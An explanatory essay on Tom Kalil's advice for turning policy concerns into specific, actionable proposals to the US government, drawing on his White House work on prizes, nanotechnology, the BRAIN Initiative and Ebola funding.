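# Tom Kalil's advice on bringing specific, actionable proposals to government

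## Who Tom Kalil is and what he means by a policy entrepreneur

Tom Kalil is an American science and technology policy adviser who worked in the White House for 16 years, under Presidents Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. He now teaches other people how to bring proposals to government, and part of that teaching grew out of a conversation he often had with visitors to his office. He described it in Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur* (2023), a podcast interview. Visitors would say that the issue they worked on was extremely important. Kalil would reply that he was "prepared to stipulate that" for the purposes of the meeting, and ask what they wanted him to do. They would tell him to make it a priority. When he asked what that would look like, they often had no answer.

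Kalil's explanation is that government was a black box to these people, who knew their subject but not who in Washington could do what about it. Their meetings were close to useless for officials, because an official who fully accepted that an issue mattered still didn't know what to do about it. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, that policymakers already have a long list of problems and do not thank anyone for adding to it. For visitors who got stuck, he invented what might be called the Oval Office test. He asked them to imagine that the President had offered to phone anyone on their behalf, and to say whom the President should call and what he should ask that person to do.

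Kalil came to the White House through campaign work. In the summer of 1987 he volunteered in the issues department of Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign, where he learned to master new subjects quickly, build a network of outside advisers, and stay up until the work was done, because the deadlines could not be extended. Some of the people he worked for there later worked for Clinton, and in 1993, still in his twenties, Kalil joined the new National Economic Council (NEC), the White House body that coordinates economic policy, to work on technology. After a period at the University of California, Berkeley, he returned under Obama and spent 2009 to 2017 at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where he recruited a team of about 20 people, many of them early in their careers. He then became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropic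 organisation, and now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors. His degree was in political science and international economics, and he describes his value as carrying ideas between researchers and policymakers who rarely meet.

### Influence without authority

In the Clinton years Kalil had a desk, a phone, a computer and a business card with "The White House" on it, but no large staff or budget of his own. To get something done, he had to work out whose agreement it needed and persuade those people, none of whom reported to him. He calls this influence without authority. OSTP was similar. The introduction to Statecraft's interview with Kalil, *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, describes the office as mainly advisory, with relatively little formal power.

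White House staff can sometimes compel an agency to act by tightening its budget or taking the argument to a higher political level. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, advises them to do so as little as possible and observes that they seldom do. Experienced agency representatives know this and use it to their agency's advantage. Because these representatives are also overwhelmed by their regular jobs and can tell when a political promise is unlikely to come true, White House staff have to persuade them.

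Kalil's own stories suggest that a person who can't use orders or money to persuade others relies a lot on reputation. In 1993 he was one of a handful of people in the White House who talked to computer networking researchers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an internet connection 100 to 200 times faster than a dial-up modem, and on it he saw Mosaic, an early web browser. He told his colleagues what was coming, and most of them first heard of the internet from him. Years later, when he argued for a National Nanotechnology Initiative, they remembered that he had been right before. He also won people over by letting them take credit. If an agency badly wanted its own official to introduce the President at an event, Kalil's team agreed, because they thought getting the work done mattered more than who got the honour.

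The arrangement let Kalil take an interest in almost anything, whereas an official with a programme to run would get strange looks for offering opinions on somebody else's. His division was called technology and innovation, and the office joked that the name covered everything. His team could work the same way. Maya Shankar, a neuroscience postdoc in her late twenties, wanted the US government to have a unit like Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies findings from psychology to public programmes. She arrived with no money for it, but by Kalil's account she recruited 20 behavioural scientists into government, started 60 collaborations with agencies, and secured an executive order from Obama that made the unit official.

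"Without authority" needs some qualification. Kalil also told Wiblin and Harris that many people show up when the President, or even someone who works for the President, invites them to a meeting. A university researcher doesn't have that borrowed authority. When Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, raised roughly this objection, Kalil agreed that an outsider needs at least one partner inside government, but thought people overestimate how senior that partner must be. Cabinet and sub-cabinet officials settle many questions without the President. Congressional staff in their twenties also settle many, in effect, if the member they work for chairs the right committee.

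### The essay and the interview

*Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House: Getting Things Done in Large Organizations*, a 2017 essay for the journal *Innovations*, sets out what Kalil had learned. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists quotes his reason for writing it in *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Kalil argues that people who have done this work gain tacit knowledge, which they can use but struggle to put into words. This knowledge is hard to pass on because, in his comparison, acquiring it is more like learning to ride a bicycle than memorising a formula.

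The essay begins with Kalil's career and moves on to advice, with six pages on the first and ten on the second, according to a blog post by a digital education staff member at the University of Bristol. The advice takes the form of maxims. The Helen Brown Group, whose readers do research for fundraisers, counted 12, including finding allies, thinking of the end at the beginning, and making the schedule your friend. Kalil's team at OSTP had collected such sayings on a whiteboard that belonged to his deputy, Kumar Garg. Neither reader works in government and both found plenty to use, which suggests that the advice is at least as much about large organisations as about Washington. The Bristol blogger called it "Nothing earth-shattering perhaps but good solid advice", which seems fair. Kalil might not mind that description, since he has compared himself to Sherlock Holmes, whose deductions disappoint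 people once he explains them.

The 2019 interview covers much of the same material. Robert Wiblin recorded it for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. He asked Kalil how to get a job in the White House and what to do once there. Kalil described the Oval Office test and a second exercise about a magic laptop that makes any press release you write on it come true.

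### Two definitions of a policy entrepreneur

Kalil gives his most formal definition in the essay's first paragraph, which The Living Library reprints. He writes that on a good day he and his colleagues served as "policy entrepreneurs" who came up with new ideas or spotted other people's, worked through the options, supported a sound decision, made sure that someone implemented it and tracked the results. In conversation he prefers an analogy to a commercial entrepreneur, who notices an unmet need and builds a product for it. A policy entrepreneur notices something the government should start or stop doing, figures out which coalition could bring that about and then builds it.

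Kalil describes two kinds of policy entrepreneurs. Some care about a single issue, like Jennifer Erickson on his OSTP team, who worked on shortening the waiting list for organ transplants. Kalil would tell her at midnight to go home and sleep. Others, including Kalil, are generalists who regularly get ideas from other people. A group of scientists and engineers brought him the idea for the BRAIN Initiative, a federal neuroscience programme he helped to launch.

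The term "policy entrepreneur" long predates Kalil's use of it. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, although Mintrom (2019) points out in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* that he was not the first to use it. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs can be inside or outside government, in elected office, an interest group or a research organisation. They are all willing to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return".

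Kingdon defines policy entrepreneurs by what they invest, so someone who campaigns for a reform for twenty years and loses still counts. In the 2023 interview, Kalil reserved the term for someone capable of getting something to happen in the world. He also includes implementation and monitoring in their work, whereas Kingdon was mainly explaining how an idea gets onto the government's agenda. For practical purposes, the two definitions can be combined to describe a policy entrepreneur as a person inside or outside government who invests time, energy and reputation in getting a particular policy adopted and carried out.

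Can anyone become one? Mintrom, who has studied such people since the 1990s, lists five attributes that they tend to have:

- ambition for a cause
- social acuity, meaning a good sense of what other people think and want
- credibility
- sociability
- tenacity

He separates these attributes from skills such as negotiating, building a team and making an argument, which universities teach. The attributes take longer to nurture, and Mintrom is not sure people can readily acquire them. Goldman is more hopeful. She says the skills and strategies of policy entrepreneurship are relatively easy to learn, though her organisation trains people in them and so has some stake in the answer.

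I think Kalil's experience as a manager fits Mintrom better, judging by whom he hired. He wanted people who already had an initial theory of what they hoped to accomplish and who would, in his phrase, run through walls to do it. Even then he sometimes chose wrong, and he was glad that many appointments ended after about a year. His team's record reflects both good teaching and careful selection, so we can't tell from it how much the maxims would help someone he would not have picked.

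### Streams and windows

More broadly, Kingdon asked why governments take up some ideas and not others. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen, who in 1972 described organisations as places where people come and go, goals are unclear, and people with solutions look for problems to attach them to. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes Kingdon's resulting model, in which three largely independent streams run through government. The first is problems competing for attention. The second is policy ideas, which specialists inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also includes changes as small as the appointment of a new judge.

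The streams stay separate most of the time, but a crisis, an election or the annual budget can open a policy window, a limited period in which change is easier. A policy entrepreneur uses the window to attach a favoured solution to a problem that politicians suddenly want to solve.

Kalil told Wiblin and Harris about a case that follows this pattern closely. During an Ebola crisis, he knew that the administration would have to ask Congress for emergency money because nobody had budgeted for the disease. He had also been to a briefing on a DARPA programme that aimed to cut the time between identifying a new pathogen and having a treatment. Its researchers would identify a survivor's protective antibodies and make a synthetic genetic construct that encoded them, which would be much faster than developing a vaccine in the usual way. Kalil got money for the programme added to the emergency request.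 He thought it might help with Ebola, but he was mainly thinking of the next disease, or an engineered one. The problem was Ebola, the idea was DARPA's existing programme, and the political opening was the coming vote in Congress on emergency funds.

Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon's warning that once a policy window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Goldman gives the example of Julian Elliott, an Australian doctor who published a plan in 2014 for "living" medical guidelines that experts update continually as research comes in. He and his colleagues tried it on stroke and diabetes. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, they had a method that worked, and Australia's clinicians got nationally agreed guidance that a taskforce reviewed every week. A visitor who asks for an issue to be made a priority but brings no proposal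 is badly placed to use such a moment.

Kalil uses the phrase "policy windows" himself, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide for donors, treats spotting them as the basis of the work. But Kingdon explains why policies change, usually after the fact, while Kalil instructs the person trying to change one. Kalil also traces the Oval Office test to his stuck visitors rather than to political science. Goldman complains that the academic work is largely descriptive and theoretical, and that most policy entrepreneurs have had to learn the practical side on the job. Scholars also cite Kingdon's framework far more often than they set out to apply or test it. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 whose abstracts stated that aim.

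Kingdon's work gives Kalil's readers some reason to doubt how much policy entrepreneurs can do. Kingdon compared those in the US federal government to surfers waiting for the big wave, which Cairney takes to mean that the environment explains more than the entrepreneur's skill. Cairney adds that later studies of smaller countries and of local government found entrepreneurs with more power than Kingdon allowed. When Wiblin asked whether people or institutions matter more, Kalil said both, and recalled times when he felt "under constrained". For example, he decided to work on nanotechnology though no interest group wanted him to. But he also told Clearer Thinking that nobody opposed him because hardly anyone in government outside the science agencies had heard of nanotechnology then. On the 1996 Telecommunications Act, where parts of the industry were fighting each other, he found that the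 range of options anyone could seriously consider was much narrower.

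## Turning a concern into a specific request

The visitors who got stuck in Kalil's office hadn't yet proposed anything that anyone could oppose, so they weren't close to facing a fight like the one over the Telecommunications Act. Kalil used two thought experiments to help people arrive at a specific proposal, and he described both in a 2022 column for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy.

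### The two tests

In the full version of the Oval Office test, you have 15 minutes with the President, who offers to "call anyone on the planet", or several people at once, if you give him a good idea. He wants to know why the idea excites you, whom to call, and what to ask of them. In the version Kalil gave Wiblin and Harris, the President adds that he can direct people inside government, because he is their boss, but can only challenge people outside it.

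In the magic laptop test, you imagine having a laptop on which "any press release that you write will come true". You write a headline that states the goal, several paragraphs of context, and a paragraph or two about each party that has agreed to do something. Each commitment takes the form "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C". It has to be plausible that every organization in the press release would be willing and able to act. For instance, you can't have a company act directly against its shareholders' interests.

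Without that constraint, the laptop would encourage daydreaming. Kalil's 2017 essay has follow-up questions for people who run into the constraint, and the University of Bristol blogger lists them. If the people you'd call are unwilling or unable, could you change their situation or the proposal? Is there an existing forum or mechanism that could carry the idea forward?

Almost everybody agrees that government should reward innovation, but that sentence doesn't specify A, B or C. "Government" is too broad for A, the actor. Kalil told Greenberg that it is not always a useful level of abstraction, because particular departments and agencies act, alone or together. "Reward" is too broad for B, the action, because patents, tax credits, grants and prizes all reward innovation and different people control each of them. C, the goal, is missing. It would need to specify the area in which innovation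 should increase and how anyone would know that it had.

A proposal can also have an actor, an action and a goal, but no reason to think that the action will lead to the goal. Kalil described a typical case to Statecraft, in which someone joins OSTP with an interest in a research area and decides to write a report on the gaps in federal funding for it. They hold workshops, draft the report, get agencies to clear it, and then post it online. Kalil would ask what happens next, because a published report doesn't solve the problem by itself.

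Kalil eventually got something done about rewarding innovation. In his form, the request would be roughly that Congress pass a law letting the head of any federal agency offer prizes of up to $50 million, so that agencies can set a goal and pay whoever reaches it. Turning the vague sentence into this request takes several steps, the first of which is mostly reading.

### What is already happening

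Kalil calls this stage homework. This means finding out what the government already does about the problem, who shapes policy on it inside and outside government, what those people believe and want, and what people have tried in other fields that might work here. When Kalil began reading about asteroids that might hit the Earth, he found that NASA was spending fairly little on them, though most people would assume the agency was already dealing with the problem. That gave him a specific point to raise with NASA's leadership, and the deputy administrator, Lori Garver, shared his interest.

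Someone researching prizes would have found that Congress had authorized only some agencies to award them, with differing powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) reports that Congress let DARPA award prizes in 1999, did the same for NASA and the Department of Energy in 2005, and gave a few other agencies narrower powers over the next two years. Kalil had worked on the DARPA authority under Clinton. DARPA used it to run races for self-driving cars, and a team won on the second attempt. Kalil says Larry Page of Google was at the finish line and hired the winners, whose work led to the self-driving car company Waymo.

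By the time Kalil returned to the White House in 2009, he could ask why DARPA, NASA and a few other agencies were able to offer prizes when most had no law of their own authorizing them. A congressional aide could act on that question much more easily than on whether government should reward innovation.

### Naming an actor who can say yes

Kalil tells people to look for actors with unusual leverage. He borrows an image from the inventor Buckminster Fuller: a tiny device called a trim tab moves the rudder that steers an ocean liner. Kalil's example is Walmart, which announced that it would make its supply chain greener. Walmart had about 180,000 suppliers, and they all paid attention when it asked for something. Kalil thinks the announcement did far more good than a donation to an environmental charity would have.

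The right request to make of government depends on how an agency gets its money and who in it decides. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, funds basic research at universities and supports its existing fields more or less permanently. It isn't going to drop condensed matter physics this year to pay for research on responses to engineered pathogens. If you want more federal research on those responses, a realistic request is for new money, and it has to go to the people who write the President's budget and to Congress.

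DARPA works differently. In 2019 Kalil put its budget at $3.5 billion and said that its projects end after about four years, which leaves around a quarter of the money free for new ones each year. The director does not necessarily choose these projects. A candidate for programme manager arrives with an idea and has to defend it against the Heilmeier questions, which George Heilmeier devised when he ran the agency in the 1970s. The candidate has to say in plain language what they are trying to do, and explain how people do it today, what is new in their approach, who cares, and what the risks, cost, timetable and tests of success are. So the way to influence DARPA is to find a first-rate researcher who has good answers and would move to Washington for four years. Kalil told Statecraft that if you went to the director with only the idea, the director would probably ask whether anyone already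 at DARPA could pitch it and run it.

Neither request would work at the Department of Labor. Kalil said in 2023 that the department had no research budget and lacked the mandate and culture to ask how much better things could be. Someone who wants research on job training first has to ask for an agency that can do it.

Much of this is public. Anyone can look up the backgrounds, programmes and technical goals of DARPA's 130 or so programme managers. The rest has to come from people who have worked there.

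### Choosing among five policy levers

Once you know who should act, you have to decide how they should act. Kalil told Greenberg that he focused on five policy levers when he worked for the President.

| Policy lever | What happens | Kalil's example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Congress passes a law and the President signs it | Prize authority for every agency |
| Budget | The President proposes money and Congress agrees to it | Increases for the agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative |
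| Executive action | An agency uses powers that Congress has already given it | The International Entrepreneur Rule, a pathway for immigrants who start companies |
| Convening | The President invites people to the White House or issues a call to action | A campaign to get computer science into high schools |
| Recruitment | The government hires people with skills it lacks | The US Digital Service, after the website healthcare.gov failed at its launch |

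The examples also show when each lever makes sense. Kalil's team used executive action on immigration because Congress clearly wasn't going to pass a bill. Obama used convening on computer science because the United States has about 15,000 school districts and no national education minister, so nobody in the federal government controls what schools teach. Convening has an obvious limit, as Wiblin noted, because chief executives may come to the White House, express support and then go home and do what they had planned anyway. Kalil agreed that they won't do anything that seriously hurts their shareholders, and said that getting them to do so requires a law. He had more luck where companies could all gain. For example, firms in some regions were poaching each other's technical workers, so he asked them to work with training providers to produce more.

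Policy change doesn't always require legislation, though many outsiders assume it does. Renaissance Philanthropy lists this assumption among the common myths and cites a new immigration service rule that led to a 30 percent rise in use of the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. An outsider who thinks only Congress can change policy may give up during gridlock when an agency could have acted in months.

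Kalil took the prize proposal to Congress mainly because laws last. A new administration that disliked prizes could repeal an executive order on its own, but repealing a law takes another vote in Congress. An order also could not have given agencies new powers. Passing a law takes longer and may fail, but the prize proposal could tolerate the delay and risk because it cost little and threatened no one in particular. A reform with rich opponents might do better to accept a rule that can be adopted now, even if it is easier to undo.

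Congress passed the law in 2010 as part of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act. Kalil usually says that it lets agencies offer prizes "of up to $50 million", which is slightly off. Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, an agency can exceed $50 million if it gives two congressional committees 30 days' written notice. The agency's head must approve any competition that awards more than $1 million. Someone must also have thought through the practical problems of funding prizes in advance. Agencies often have to spend their money within about two years, but nobody knows how long a prize will take to win, so money Congress appropriates for prizes stays available until the agency spends it. An agency also can't announce a prize until it has the full amount or a written commitment for it.

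Agencies did use the law. Kalil counted over 800 competitions on the government's prize website in April 2019 and well over 1,000 in February 2023. These totals probably overstate use of the 2010 law a little, because agencies also run prizes under older powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, which counts the two separately, agencies had 7 competitions running under the 2010 law in fiscal year 2011 and 67 in 2018, and the money on offer rose from $247,000 to over $37 million. Half of the prizes in 2018 were worth $80,000 or less, so the famous $50 million figure is far from typical. Growth seems to have continued, judging by *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (Kempe, 2024), which summarised the official report on fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

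### Does B lead to C?

Despite all those competitions, the Congressional Research Service could find only limited information in 2020 on whether federal prizes spur innovation. Congress does require a report every two years that explains, for each competition, why a prize was a better method than a grant or contract and how it advanced the agency's mission.

Someone making the case for prizes in 2009 would have had to rely on individual successes and an argument about incentives. Kalil likes to point out that the federal government had about $2.6 trillion in loan guarantees, which are promises to pay if a borrower fails, and hardly any promises to pay if somebody succeeds. With a prize, an agency doesn't have to guess in advance which team or method will work. The argument is strongest when success is clearly defined. The Ansari X Prize, for example, offered $10 million for a privately funded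 rocket that could carry the equivalent of three people up 100 kilometres and do it again within two weeks, which is easy to verify. In much of science, researchers know the question but have no idea what success will look like, and Kalil agrees that prizes suit such work badly.

A proposal should include that kind of concession, along with the costs and the objections. Wiblin raised two good objections, that the government might pay far too much for something easy and that businesses might collect prizes for work they were going to do anyway. Kalil added that an agency can set a goal so hard that nobody reaches it, offer a prize too small to tempt anyone, or choose a target that contestants can technically meet with something useless. Small firms may also be unable to wait until the end for their money, so he suggests paying at milestones, as NASA did with SpaceX. He estimates that NASA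 spent about $400 million on a capability that would have cost $2 billion to $4 billion by its usual methods.

Some requests fail once their costs are stated honestly. Solar storms could knock out the electric grid, and some officials under Obama worked on the problem. But part of the remedy is to stockpile huge, expensive transformers, and power companies have no incentive to buy them, so the government would have to force or pay the companies to do it. Kalil observed that people who focus on one issue can always produce a long list of things it would be prudent to buy, and that such requests tend to fail when the money has to come from something else.

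### Policy readiness as a final check

Kalil uses the term "policy readiness" for how well a proposal has dealt with all this. He took the idea from NASA and the Defense Department, which rate technologies by how close they are to use. He offers a list of questions rather than a scale, but the purpose is similar. Policymakers are short of time and more likely to consider an idea if someone has already answered the questions they would ask. The Federation of American Scientists' *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas* lists twelve main questions, several of which go beyond the steps above.

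Some items on Kalil's list are about whether the government should be involved at all. Anyone making a proposal needs to explain why markets won't solve the problem, and should also consider how governments fail, for example when an interest group captures a regulator. Vaccines for diseases of the poor are a standard case for government action, because companies can't justify the research to shareholders when the patients have no money. Another item is the problem's root cause. Toyota's method for finding it is to ask "why" five times rather than stop at the first plausible explanation.

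If officials have worked on a problem for decades without much success, they'll also want to know what is different now, and whether another country or state has done better. They'll want a way to measure progress that people can't easily game. For example, a police chief under pressure to cut violent crime might just reclassify some of the crimes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

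The remaining questions concern how other people will receive the idea and carry it out. Have experts and the people it affects criticised it, and why do its opponents disagree? They may read the data differently or have different interests, and these call for different replies. Could a pilot produce early evidence? Does the agency have people who can carry the policy out, and which decision documents would they need? What would a reporter ask? The prize proposal was weaker on these questions than on the rest of the list. After the law passed, Kalil had to look for someone to help agencies learn to use it, and as late as 2023 he said that too few people knew how to design prizes and similar incentives.

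The list makes more sense as a guide to what a proposal is missing. A newcomer could easily take it as a reason never to approach anybody, but Kalil says that some of his visitors had only the kernel of a good idea, and that he'd play "20 questions" with them to develop it.

### Concern without a solution, and a solution without evidence

Wiblin had some sympathy for the visitors with no request. He thought many issues were important without knowing what anyone should do about them, and he wondered whether people might work out solutions after getting others to care. But he recognized that it's hard to make people care when you can't offer them a single step to take. Kalil replied that such visitors are in effect saying they have thought about an issue a great deal, believe it is very important and don't know what to do, which Wiblin conceded was a bad sign.

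Kalil's advice is good for an expert who wants half an hour of an official's time. It's less convincing as a rule for everyone, and Kalil doesn't quite follow it himself. He told Wiblin that the White House sometimes held meetings because it thought an issue was important and wanted to hear the best ideas for addressing it. He also allowed that people can have some influence just by saying that an issue deserves attention, though they'll have more if they can name something that a government isn't doing and should. He objects to people handing a busy official an unsolved problem and leaving.

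The Oval Office test can also show people that they aren't ready. *A key power of the president is to coordinate the execution*, a LessWrong post responding to the 2019 interview, applied the test to the risk that AI might cause human extinction. Its author concluded that anyone who got 15 minutes with the President at that time would waste them, because the field had no concrete plan to offer. One commenter found this strange, since the government could surely fund scholarships, a research institute, or a committee to look into the risk. Another replied that setting up a committee is a well-known way to kill a proposal. A third thought the 15-minute standard works only when everyone can keep doing roughly what they already do under a shared banner, not when they need to do something different or unusually difficult. Kalil's constraint about willing and able actors does push people towards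 what is feasible now. For harder cases, he would presumably suggest changing what actors are willing or able to do, by law if necessary, but that is a much bigger request than a phone call.

The opposite mistake is to arrive with a solution that doesn't work. In the 2022 column, Kalil warns that someone who strongly believes the world can be changed may push a proposal without reasonable evidence for it or miss its unintended consequences. He recommends *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott's book about grand government schemes that failed. His own example is government funding for flat panel displays, which came after Korea and Japan had come to dominate the market. That request had an actor and an action and would have passed either thought experiment, but he doesn't think much came of it.

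His remedy is to increase funding as the evidence improves. Governments should give modest amounts to new ideas, medium-sized grants to evaluate the promising ones, and large grants to expand those that rigorous evaluation shows have high benefits for their cost. When experts disagree about the best route to an important goal, a government can also fund several and see which works, but an individual researcher usually can't afford to. Kalil tried to make bets that didn't rely on a single approach. The nanotechnology initiative, for example, was a bet that materials behave in new and useful ways at very small scales, and didn't depend on any particular material. For people who are still unsure, he suggests starting with "no regrets" policies, which look sensible on almost any assumption.

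Staged funding suits programmes that can be run at different sizes. It is harder to apply to a law, which Congress either passes or doesn't, but Congress extended the power to offer prizes in a similar way. One agency had it in 1999, a handful had it by 2007, and all of them had it from 2010. Evaluation was the weak point. Congress gave the power to every agency because of some striking successes, and a decade later its own researchers still couldn't say how well it worked.

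## Getting a proposal decided and carried out

A good proposal can still sit in an official's inbox for years. Someone has to write it into a document that has force, and then people who may have had no part in the decision have to carry it out. Kalil's favourite example of a proposal that got through these steps is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme on materials and devices between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2005 article by Kalil and Neal Lane, who had been Clinton's science adviser, describes in detail how the programme began. The account comes from two of the people who pushed hardest for it.

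### Partners and allies

The initiative grew out of meetings that programme officers at the National Science Foundation and other agencies had held since 1996 to compare their nanotechnology research. They had the technical knowledge but needed somebody in the White House to argue for more money. In 1998 Kalil became co-chair of the committee that planned the initiative. In an interview, *Taking some initiative in D.C* (Karoub, 2005), he credited a "very strong partnership" between political appointees like himself and entrepreneurial civil servants, especially Mike Roco of the National Science Foundation.

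An outsider may have to go through more people to find such a partner. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that even if you can't get a memo to the President, you may know someone who knows someone who can. Jennifer Erickson did something like this after she left his team. She and Greg Segal, who runs the nonprofit Organize, wanted to reform the national organ transplant network and took the issue to her old office, among others. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, they had data showing that more than 28,000 organs a year were not being recovered. Congress eventually passed a law that let the government hire more than one contractor to run the network.

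Without a partner, you may still get friendly meetings, but nobody can tell you afterwards who is working on the proposal.

A partner alone is rarely enough, because other people can usually block or ignore the idea. Once Kalil knew whom he needed, he asked why agreeing would be in their interest, who should deliver the message, and whether one member of the coalition could remove an obstacle for another. In Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation*, he explained that he needed the heads of three agencies for the BRAIN Initiative. He couldn't compel them, but all three agreed.

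Kalil gave agencies a reason to join the nanotechnology initiative. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, had told each agency roughly how much to request. Kalil told the heads of the science agencies that if they requested more than that for nanotechnology, he would fight for the increase. They could believe him because the National Economic Council (NEC), where he worked, had a large say in the final stages of the budget. OMB's director had also set aside money for new initiatives and increases to existing programmes, so no agency had to give up something it already had.

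Kalil then had to persuade people who knew nothing about the science. Researchers told him about molecular electronics that could store 10<sup>15</sup> bits per cubic centimetre and materials with a Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) of so many gigapascals. He told Wiblin and Harris that he "turned that into English" by saying that the government might be able to store the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, make materials stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight, and detect tumours before they were visible to the human eye. He had asked the researchers for goals that were ambitious but not unrealistic, so the slogans had some technical basis.

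Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, puts more weight on the National Science Foundation than on Kalil in explaining the initiative. The agency was politically weak when Congress founded it in 1950, and it learned to defend basic science by promising benefits to society and to win supporters by paying for research infrastructure. Gallo finds both strategies in the nanotechnology initiative. Kalil's sugar cube was a good line, but it fitted an argument the agency had been making for decades.

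### Who owns the paper

Kalil points out that policymakers do things with words, much as a priest does when pronouncing a couple married. They use some documents to frame and make decisions. A decision memo, for example, gives the President the background, the options and the arguments for and against each, with a box to tick. They use other documents to put a decision into effect, and the right document depends on what you want to happen.

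| Aim | Document | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agencies to act | Executive order or presidential memorandum | The President |
| Make a rule under existing powers | Draft rule for public comment, then a final rule | The agency |
| Change the law | Bill or amendment | Congress |
| Get new money | Budget proposal, then an appropriation | The President, then Congress |
| Pay for research | Request for proposals | The funding agency |
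| Have several agencies fund research together | Shared request for proposals and a memorandum of understanding | The agencies |

Someone has to draft each of these documents before it takes effect, and Kalil's team had a maxim, "talk to who owns the paper". When colleagues asked him how he got lines into the State of the Union address, he would tell them that he had talked to the speechwriter. He admitted to Statecraft that the hard part was building a relationship with the speechwriter. An outsider can still ask who is drafting a document and when that person will finish, and then find someone who knows them.

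The President's budget was the most important document for nanotechnology, so Lane and Kalil worked with OMB's professional staff on the reasons for spending more, including the argument that companies wouldn't pay for research that might take 20 years to produce anything. A mention in the State of the Union also helped. The speechwriters tried to cut it because Clinton's addresses always ran long, but Clinton told them to leave it in.

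People who skip this step often end up with a report that nobody is bound to act on, like the one on research gaps that Kalil's new recruits wanted to write. A report by the US Digital Service did help bring about the organ transplant law, but Erickson and Segal were already campaigning for a specific change. In *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity*, the Federation of American Scientists suggests fitting an idea into a bill or report that someone in government already has to produce every year.

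### Making it easy to agree

Officials have more to do than they have time for, and most requests add to their work. When Kalil wanted help from John Holdren, who ran OSTP under Obama, he tried not to pass the work on to him. He would ask whether Holdren would email a Cabinet secretary if Kalil drafted the message. Holdren usually said yes, and might add a line about the last time he and the secretary had dinner.

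Kalil did the same with agencies that had no one to work on an idea. He first asked whether the agency had an expert on the subject and, if not, whether it had the budget to hire one. If it had neither, he told Statecraft, he might offer to supply a person at no cost, provided the agency could come up with a desk and a phone. When the agency had money but wanted to avoid a long search, he could point to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an agency borrow a particular person from a university, a state or local government, or certain nonprofits for up to four years. Kalil got a number of his own staff this way.

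All this depends on knowing what is hard for the other person. An official who agrees with everything you say and then does nothing may not have time to write the memo. In that case, giving them a draft helps far more than another meeting about why the issue matters. If the official privately thinks the idea is bad, a draft won't help much.

### Deadlines and the next step

Government work tends to drift without a deadline, so Kalil's team looked for events that would create one. If the President was going to speak about the BRAIN Initiative in two weeks, the staff could tell everyone involved that he needed their part by then. When Obama invited science fair winners to the White House, the team spent the weeks beforehand asking companies and other organisations what they would commit to doing for science education. People who can't use a presidential event can work backwards from dates already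 on Washington's calendar, such as the State of the Union and the annual defence bill.

A deadline can be set before the project exists. In the mid-1990s John Gage of Sun Microsystems imagined a "NetDay" on which engineers would wire California's schools to the internet, and he mocked up a web page for it. Kalil passed the page to Vice President Gore. Gore thought the event was already organised and told Clinton, who decided to announce it. Kalil and Gage had a week to persuade chief executives to support an event that didn't exist. Gage then built a map of all 12,000 schools that people could use to volunteer, and tens of thousands did. Kalil calls it a positive self-fulfilling prophecy, though it could have failed if the executives had refused.

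The Ebola request had an even tighter deadline. Dan Wattendorf, the DARPA programme manager who had briefed Kalil before the outbreak, confirmed that he could use extra money. Kalil took the idea to OMB on a Friday afternoon. Officials there sent it around and told him that everyone was opposed, but that they would include it if he got everyone to agree by Monday. He and Wattendorf phoned the agencies, whose leaders referred them to more technical staff, who eventually agreed. Kalil had a partner with an existing programme and knew which document he needed to change. The deadline also forced the agencies to settle their objections over a weekend.

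Kalil told Hear This Idea that Wattendorf had also funded Moderna to work on infectious disease, and that the company would otherwise have worked on cancer. If he's right, the DARPA programme mattered a great deal when COVID-19 arrived. But his claim is about Wattendorf's programme and doesn't show what the emergency money added.

Most projects move more slowly than this and can stall without anyone noticing. Another maxim on the whiteboard was "People never follow up". The White House would hold a meeting and assume work had begun. The person responsible would run into an obstacle and not mention it, or an agency that heard from the White House only once would conclude the matter wasn't a priority. Kalil's remedy was to save time at the end of each meeting to agree on the next step, to invite people to call if they got stuck, and to check in if they didn't call. The University of Bristol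 blogger adds the 2017 essay's advice to ask people whether they think they can complete the task, write down what they promised, and find out why if they don't do it.

### After the announcement

Kalil found that announcing a policy was "maybe a third of the way through". When the President issued an order, some agencies did something meaningful, while others did the least they thought they could get away with. An agency that did little might be overwhelmed, unexcited by the idea or short of people who could do the work. Late in an administration, an agency might have so many executive orders that it picked the ones that looked most doable. Obama cared more about science education than his Department of Education did, and Kalil's team had to keep reminding the department.

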